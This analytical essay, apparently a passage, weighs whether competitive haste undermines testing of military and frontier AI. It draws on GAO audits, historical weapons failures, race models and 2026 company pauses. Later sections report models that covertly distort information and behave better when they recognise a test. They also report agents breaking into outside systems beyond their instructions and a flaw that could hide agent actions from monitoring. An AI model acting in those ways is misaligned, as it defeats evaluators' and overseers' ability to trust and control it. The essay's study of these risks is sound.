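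Even then, officials justified testing as a way to speed up adoption, reasoning that accurate, trustworthy systems would overcome soldiers' hesitancy. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, calls the memo's tenets important but not binding.

In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth described a race in which "speed wins" and judged delay more dangerous than "the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment usually means that an AI system pursues the goals its makers and users intend.) He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and a board that could waive any requirement not set by law. Thirty days is long enough to run a model through thousands of prepared questions, but short for an operational test.

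In a speech at SpaceX the same month, Hegseth treated barriers in testing and evaluation as operational risks. Tests, however, are mainly meant to reduce the risk of failure in operations. He is right that a slow test can also lead to deaths, but whether it does depends on how long the test takes and what it would find.

The strategy also redefined "Responsible AI," which GAO reports now means using models without "usage policy constraints" that could limit lawful military uses. Those constraints are a supplier's rules about what customers may do with its model, so removing them gives a commander no evidence of whether the model works.

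### The operational test office

Congress created an independent office in 1983 to oversee operational tests of major weapons, so that the people buying a weapon would not be the only ones judging it. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its previous staff. He argued that it did redundant work and expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year, roughly 0.035 percent of a defence budget of about $850 billion.

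The law still requires operational tests for major programmes, and the services still run them. But the office now has fewer people to question a test plan or notice that a service has left something out. Such omissions can be deadly, as when the V-22 Osprey's managers skipped most of the planned tests of a condition that later killed 19 people. The staff cut may matter less for small AI tools, many of which would probably never have reached the office.

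In August 2025 the Pentagon also placed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who had reported to the Deputy Secretary, under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and a prominent advocate of AI in the department. The officer already led both AI adoption and Responsible AI, and so had to promote AI while overseeing its safety. The Bureau of Ordnance had the same conflict of interest when it judged complaints about the Mark 14 torpedo, which it had designed.

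### The case for speed

Hegseth's main complaint is that the department works on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". He said in the same speech that military AI "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future". The head of Brave1, which launched the "Test in Ukraine" programme for foreign weapons, made a similar point. Sullivan quotes him as saying that in Ukraine "there's no need to wait months for testing permits".

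The best argument for their view is that programmers can repair software quickly. In 1991 they corrected the Patriot's clock error within five days of receiving the Israeli data, whereas the Navy took 21 months to repair the Mark 14. If an AI tool is 70 percent as useful as its corrected version will be, and the correction takes half a month, users of the faulty tool lose the equivalent of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 months of use. Under the simple rule for fielding first, testing first is then worthwhile only if it takes less than about 4.5 days.

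But the repair time in that rule includes the time it takes to notice the fault. A team that does not monitor its tool might take a year to notice, and in that case testing first would be better if it took less than about three and a half months. Hegseth's argument therefore depends on the monitoring requested in the 2021 memo.

Whether moving fast is worth the risk also depends on what the tool does. A bad first draft of a routine report usually wastes some time. But if a tool picks out targets correctly nine times in ten, and each mistake does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, its average value per use is 0.9 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.1, and the military would be better off without it. Hegseth doesn't distinguish between these uses when he compares slowness with imperfect alignment.

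### What the auditors found

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI project. The projects included tools for recognising targets automatically, processing surveillance and helping commanders make decisions. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the detailed answers:

| Subject | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
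| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Project requirements | 4 said that none matched the Responsible AI tenets |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up or begun to |

The six teams that found risks may be doing better than the four that found none, because any tool for use in war has some risks. A team that found none may not have looked hard, or its project may have been at an early stage, as some were. The three officials who did not know about monitoring are a more serious concern, because without monitoring, a faulty tool could stay in use for a long time.

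Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are. The department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. GAO picked the ten itself rather than at random, and warned against generalising from them. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

The US defence department authorised ten posts in its Responsible AI Division in 2023, but only three were filled by February 2026. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the department's plan were unfinished in April 2026, four years after the plan was issued. The working council that was supposed to settle shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that gap.

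Most of this happened before Hegseth's strategy. GAO ran its survey between June and August 2025, and the council stopped meeting before he took office. In the terms used for the older cases, these failures look more like neglect than haste. The vacant posts are different because officials told GAO in 2026 that they were unlikely to fill them while the office was being reorganised.

The 29 unfinished efforts are mostly work on tools, procedures and resources, not untested weapons, and finishing them would not guarantee that anyone tested a particular system well. Supporters of speed could also say that a council that goes months without meeting is the kind of committee Hegseth complained about. GAO's own case is largely about speed. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports the auditors' warning that these gaps could slow the fielding of AI.

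GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter setting out its duties and how often it meets, and fix the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations, including one to settle who is responsible for what. Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, had already said in 2025 that the department had plenty of principles but too little clarity about responsibility. On 21 September 2026 three Democratic senators wrote that they feared officials had put AI adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance.

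The department may also be slow to learn from its purchases. In April 2026 GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* found that the department and three other agencies did not require officials to systematically collect lessons from buying AI, and recommended that they start requiring it. If one office discovers that its contract should have included a certain test, the next office may leave out the same test.

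### How fast the military is using AI

A policy of moving fast does not show that units are adopting AI quickly, let alone using it carelessly. The best usage figures are for office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website offering commercial AI models to its staff. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* cites Michael's figures of 80,000 users that month and 1.5 million by June 2026, a nearly 19-fold increase in six months, to about 43 percent of a workforce of 3.5 million. These figures don't measure how often people use the tools or whether they check the answers, and they come from an official who wants the programme to succeed.

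Michael's favourite example is a report that Congress requires every year, which he said AI could draft in five hours instead of the 200 it would take staff. The number of such reports grew from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO data cited by Fortune (2026). If AI saved 195 hours on each one, it would save about 273,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 140 full-time staff, which would be useful but small for an organisation of this size.

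Using AI to draft reports carries risks too, though it seems harmless compared with using it to choose targets. Congress uses the reports to check on the department, so a mistake in one could hide a problem from the people best placed to notice it. Another Pentagon official said he had told a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil for a required report and "do the best you can". The quality of that report would depend on whether the team still had time to check the facts.

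Much less information is available about combat. Sullivan notes that in mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. On 27 February 2026 it labelled Anthropic a national security risk because the company restricted how the military could use its model, Claude. Less than 24 hours later, the military reportedly used Claude as it began its attack on Iran. The contracts came before Hegseth's strategy, and GenAI.mil came a month before it, so his memo making speed the official priority can't have started the rapid adoption.

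The strategy may still change how units behave. Hegseth ordered a review of the "resourcing" of exercises and experiments that do not meaningfully include AI. An officer who thinks a tool isn't ready could lose funding for saying so. In earlier programmes, schedule pressure usually came from a fixed date, such as the Osprey's funding deadline. Budget pressure could have the same effect and last longer, because it has no end date.

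### Why military AI may be "abnormal"

Sullivan's explanation for this rapid adoption is that rivalry rewards early use, others pay for many of the mistakes, and secrecy hides them.

His account of Israel's war in Gaza shows how others can be harmed even when a system works as intended. With AI tools called Lavender and Habsora, he writes, the Israeli military went from identifying 50 targets a year to 100 a day, or 730 times as many. Nobody outside knows the real error rate, but if, hypothetically, 2 percent of the targets were wrong in both periods, the errors would rise from one a year to two a day even though the tools were no less accurate than people.

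Strikes on correctly chosen targets also add to civilian harm. The law of war prohibits strikes whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with their military advantage, and commanders judge each strike separately. Striking more lawful targets can therefore kill many more civilians in total without any strike breaking the rule.

Sullivan's point about secrecy matters most for testing. Part of the 2026 strategy is in classified annexes, and the government can use the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court. Even the military may not know how often its AI is wrong, because after a strike it often can't establish who was in the building. Supporters of speed rely on quick feedback, which would then be missing for the uses where mistakes do the most harm.

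Sullivan probably overstates how little armed forces suffer for their own errors. Soldiers die and commanders lose battles when weapons fail, so armed forces have reasons to want AI that works. These reasons are weaker when the victims are foreign civilians. The GAO review also shows that some outsiders can examine military projects. But the published answers describe safeguards, not how often the ten systems make mistakes, which is the information Sullivan says is missing.

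He wants governments to impose legal duties earlier, while engineers are designing a system, and to strengthen reviews before anyone uses it. These changes would help with faults that a review can find, but would do less about a system that meets every requirement and then greatly increases the number of strikes.

### The Chinese ship and the school at Minab

In 2026 an AI-assisted report wrongly flagged a Chinese ship. The AI may have introduced the error by inventing or misreading something, or it may have repeated a mistake in its source material. Somebody should have checked the report before relying on it, so automation bias is a natural suspicion, as it was with the Patriot crews, but a person can also check carefully and miss an error. Public evidence doesn't establish that skipped testing was to blame, because it doesn't show both that a test on this kind of report would have exposed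 the weakness and that somebody dropped that test.

A far more serious incident occurred on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, when a missile destroyed a girls' school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian authorities said more than 150 people had died, most of them children. According to American press reports in March, a preliminary military inquiry found that US forces had hit the school by mistake because their information about the target was out of date. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards base.

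AI's role in the strike on the school is disputed. The military was reportedly using Claude in the wider campaign, but that does not show that Claude had anything to do with this strike. Critics suspected that AI had helped to select or rank the school as a target, while others blamed the people who should have updated the records.

People misidentified targets long before AI tools existed. Sullivan cites military researchers who found that misidentification caused about half of the incidents in which American forces harmed civilians between 2007 and 2012. A misidentified target is therefore weak evidence against AI unless such errors have become more common per strike, and the public has no figures to show whether they have.

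AI could still have contributed without making an error, if it produced targets faster than people could check them. Twenty analysts working eight-hour days can spend eight hours on each target if they get 20 a day, but only 48 minutes if they get 200. An analyst with 48 minutes is less likely to look for a recent photograph and notice a playground.

If the reports about old records are right, testing the software on its own would probably not have prevented the strike, because even a reliable program gives wrong answers when its data are wrong. An operational test with real target files might have shown how many were out of date. The most direct safeguard would have been to compare the file with recent images before firing, which doesn't require delaying the system's deployment.

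## How far the comparison with AI holds

The argument from rushed weapons to AI has three steps:

1. Competition made people less careful with new technology in the past.
2. It has the same effect on the people who build and use AI.
3. AI will therefore cause failures as bad as the old ones, or worse.

The older cases only partly support the first step. Haste did harm in the V-2 programme and on the R-16's launch pad. But the Mark 14 torpedo and the Patriot failed mostly because of years of neglect, and the team that built the proximity fuze worked quickly but still tested constantly. Because competition only sometimes makes people careless, the second step needs its own evidence.

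### A model of an AI race

The best-known model of when a race makes people careless is *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

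A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. When μ is large, skill decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

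- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens at s = μ/(e × n). If that comes to 1 or more, they take full precautions. The table uses the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to give the chance of a disaster when μ is 1:

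| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80 percent | 83 percent | 83 percent |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 56 percent | 42 percent |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60 percent | 72 percent | 67 percent |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak can only win by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead.

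More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the chance of a disaster is about 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

### Objections to the model

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call that a strong assumption because research also depends on luck. In their version, two states compete, and a higher score only makes a state more likely to win. How much more likely depends on m, the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if m is 1, but more than 99 percent if m is 10.

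When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information. They quote Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

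Being behind does not always make a state reckless. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that rivals would race even if a disaster would hit everyone. If both sides suffer equally whoever causes the disaster, the loss is the same whether a side goes first or lets its rival go first. The loss therefore does not affect the choice, and each side races as if the risk did not exist.

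*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, a government either stops completely or races with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and self-interest can lead both governments to stop. In a simplified version where winning safely is worth 1 and a joint pause is worth 0, racing is worse than a joint pause even for a government certain to win, once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. The two conclusions differ mainly over what the rival will do, which matters because stopping saves a country from catastrophe only if its rival stops too.

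*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race between companies from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on the computing power they may put into research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent.

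In Gan's model, companies hurry because the first to finish wins more and because each bears only part of the risk its speed creates. Both reasons would disappear if every company published its research findings at once. Shared findings close the gap between companies, whereas knowing how strong a rival is only reveals it.

These numbers aren't evidence that companies race like this. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes his figures as illustrative. He also assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then chose a strength of competition that produced that result. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for companies to behave this way.

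### What people do in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved in a race rather than assuming it. They paired participants, who each chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development in every round. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. But each Unsafe choice raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. That chance was capped at 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

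Players chose Unsafe about equally often when the maximum risk was 60 percent and when it was 90 percent, although the researchers had predicted, before collecting data, that a higher maximum would make people more careful. A separate measure of how much risk each person liked to take did not predict their choices either.

After their planned tests failed, the researchers looked for other patterns among the 338 players they analysed. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Players who were ahead seemed to take fewer risks, as the paper's title suggests, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The evidence that people copy a reckless rival is therefore better than the evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. Both patterns need a new experiment because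 they came from this later search. Only the player who took the risk could suffer the setback, so the game is also weak evidence of how people behave when their mistakes would hurt others.

### An arms race, or the belief in one

Scharre thinks there is no AI arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which military spending grows by more than 10 percent a year, and sometimes by 20 to 25, instead of the normal 4 to 5. By that standard, AI spending was far too small to count as an arms race when Scharre wrote in 2021, and the Pentagon's four contracts with AI companies in 2025 were worth at most $800 million, or about 0.1 percent of its budget.

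But most AI investment is private, as Scharre notes, so defence budgets can't show whether companies are racing. He suggests that competition between companies may have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airline autopilots.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* warns that armed forces may cut testing because of what they believe about their rivals, whatever the level of spending. It therefore advises governments to tell each other about their testing and to avoid the phrase "AI arms race", which may encourage other countries to take shortcuts. It compares the problem with financial markets, where automated trading sometimes makes prices swing wildly. Regulators can halt trading, but nobody has that power over states.

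The evidence that leaders believe in a race is stronger than the evidence that this belief has reduced testing. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy says that "speed wins", but many of the department's gaps in AI oversight are older than the strategy. In Scharre's main example, the V-22 Osprey, managers skipped tests to meet a funding deadline, and no rival was about to field a similar aircraft. His argument is plausible, but it still lacks a case in which officials dropped a test because of what they thought another country was doing.

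### Why AI might be safer than the old weapons

Software is much quicker to repair than a torpedo. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it for every customer within hours, but it can't do this with models that users have downloaded. Military systems on closed networks may also have to wait, as the Patriot battery at Dhahran did in 1991, when corrected software took ten days to arrive.

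Trials of AI also cost little. Before the war the Navy fired two live torpedoes with its magnetic exploder, whereas testers can put thousands of questions to an AI model. As a rule of thumb, if a tool gets through n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, testers can be fairly confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. But a tool that people use a million times a day could still fail almost 1,000 times a day. The estimate also holds only if the trials resemble real use, which the Navy's torpedo trials did not.

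AI companies are not fighting a war, so delaying a product for three months mostly costs them money, whereas a country that holds back a weapon may lose territory. The lower stakes make haste harder to excuse but no less likely, as the peacetime rush to launch the R-16 showed.

Companies have their own reasons to hurry. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, profit, and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to a slowdown. Some leaders also talk as if waiting meant defeat. Trump said in September 2026 that people wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

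### Why AI might be more dangerous

When many people use one model, its faults affect all of them. Suppose 1,000 offices each rely on an AI tool with a 1 percent chance of a serious hidden fault. If they use 1,000 unrelated tools, about ten offices will probably have trouble, and the others can help them. If they all use the same tool, there is a 99 percent chance that none will have trouble and a 1 percent chance that all of them will.

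The torpedoes and merchant ships had common-mode failures too, but AI can spread a fault faster. American submarines in the Pacific took about half a year to fire their first 800 torpedoes, while a popular model could give the same wrong answer to more than 800 people in a morning. Sharing one model also means that a single correction fixes the fault for everyone.

Quick repairs help only after somebody has noticed the fault. The captain of the submarine Tinosa heard his torpedoes hit a ship without exploding, but a reader may not notice that an AI summary has left out an important fact. Wartime failures sometimes went unnoticed too, as when captains mistook torpedoes that exploded early for hits. How easily users notice an AI's errors depends on the task. They can see that a program doesn't run, but they may never discover a mistaken judgement about a patient or a target.

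Companies also keep replacing the models that testers have examined. If a thorough test takes three months and a new version comes out every two, the results always describe an outdated model. The Bureau of Ordnance made a similar mistake when it strengthened the Mark 14's firing spring, then made the torpedo faster without repeating the test.

A weapon does not behave differently because it is being tested, but an AI model may if it recognises the test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly withholding or distorting information. In their tests the rate of this behaviour fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for OpenAI's model o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for the smaller o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers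 found that models misbehaved less when they thought so. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests.

Suppose a model recognises four out of five tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 2 percent of the time otherwise. Testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.4 percent, when the rate in real use would be 2 percent. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong number.

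### Would the failures be as bad?

Even if competition makes AI companies careless, the harm could be small. American shipyards rushed thousands of welded ships into service, and fractures sank eight of them. The harm from haste depends on what the faults do and how soon somebody repairs them.

Weapons such as the Mark 14 and the R-16 give little support to the claim that AI failures would be *worse*. Their failures killed people nearby or left crews without a working weapon. In the race models, a disaster harms every competitor, including the careful ones, and the best precedents for that are biological. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention an anthrax outbreak that began at a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 100 people, and genetic evidence that the influenza epidemic of 1977 and 1978 probably began in a laboratory.

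They also describe a race in which scientists did check for the worst case. Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and urged the government to delay. Before testing the bomb, his colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, though they were still worried on the day of the test.

Whether AI could cause harm on that scale depends on whether people can keep control of it. The older cases can't show this, because those weapons had no goals of their own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who fear falling behind might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. The older cases are relevant to that warning, because it concerns how officials would weigh the risk.

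### AI agents outside their tests

In 2026 several companies' AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, accessed outside systems without permission. In July OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The same month, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests that had been set up incorrectly.

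In September OpenAI said agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, according to Condon, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The commission said the agents had not accessed anything confidential. Agents had also searched the Department of Education's site, and the department found no sign of damage. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

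Nobody outside the company can turn that count into a failure rate without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. OpenAI found many of the cases by looking back through its records after July, so part of the increase comes from better detection.

It isn't clear that haste caused the incidents. OpenAI blamed a configuration error for one in September, when a research model got limited access to the internet. None of the accounts mentions anyone cancelling a planned check to meet a deadline. But outsiders can't rule out that a company under less pressure would have checked its test systems more carefully before putting powerful agents in them.

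The incidents also weaken the argument that trials of AI do little harm. Asking a model questions harms nobody, but testing an agent that can act on other computers may harm strangers, as the B-29 prototype's last test flight did in Seattle.

### Can competitors stop?

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September, its second halt in three months. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on 1 October, so the pause began about 20 September, several days before the public heard of it. During the pause, OpenAI had other agents try to escape from its test systems and fixed the weaknesses they found.

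METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, also found weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide some of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes. To that extent OpenAI was judging its own work, as the Bureau of Ordnance had.

Anthropic's pause was different because no accident prompted it. On 30 November its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would delay its next flagship model. The delay affects pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that it will last at least six weeks, until January, and that smaller-scale research is continuing.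 Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. These moves fit the argument in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that fierce competition draws people away from safety research, since people moved toward safety work when the company slowed down.

These pauses disprove the strongest version of the race argument, that no company can stop while its rivals carry on. Both companies stopped for a while, though no law required it. Anthropic did so less than two weeks after raising $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing in history. According to Huamani and Chan, OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

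But the pauses were short. Gan's common rule would delay the companies by 51 months, and six weeks is less than 3 percent of that. A short pause may also set a company back only a little. In Gan's model, a company that halves the share of its computing power devoted to research finishes only about four months later, because its stock of computers keeps growing.

Gan expects rivals to slow down only partly if one company pauses, so a pause by one company would also do much less than a rule for all of them. Some of the leading companies say they want a common rule. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom" and called for slower progress. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Later that month, six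 AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it sets no limit on speed. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there were still no new laws, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

Amodei now wants Congress to require, among other things, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. His suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic would gain if rules kept out smaller rivals. But if that were its only aim, it would have no obvious reason to delay its own flagship model.

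Others think Amodei asks for too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He and Lifland disagree about whether a rival would stop too, which is also where the two models of a shared catastrophe differ.

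Better evidence could come early in 2027. Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January. If it does so while a rival trains a stronger model, it will give up far more than either company has so far.
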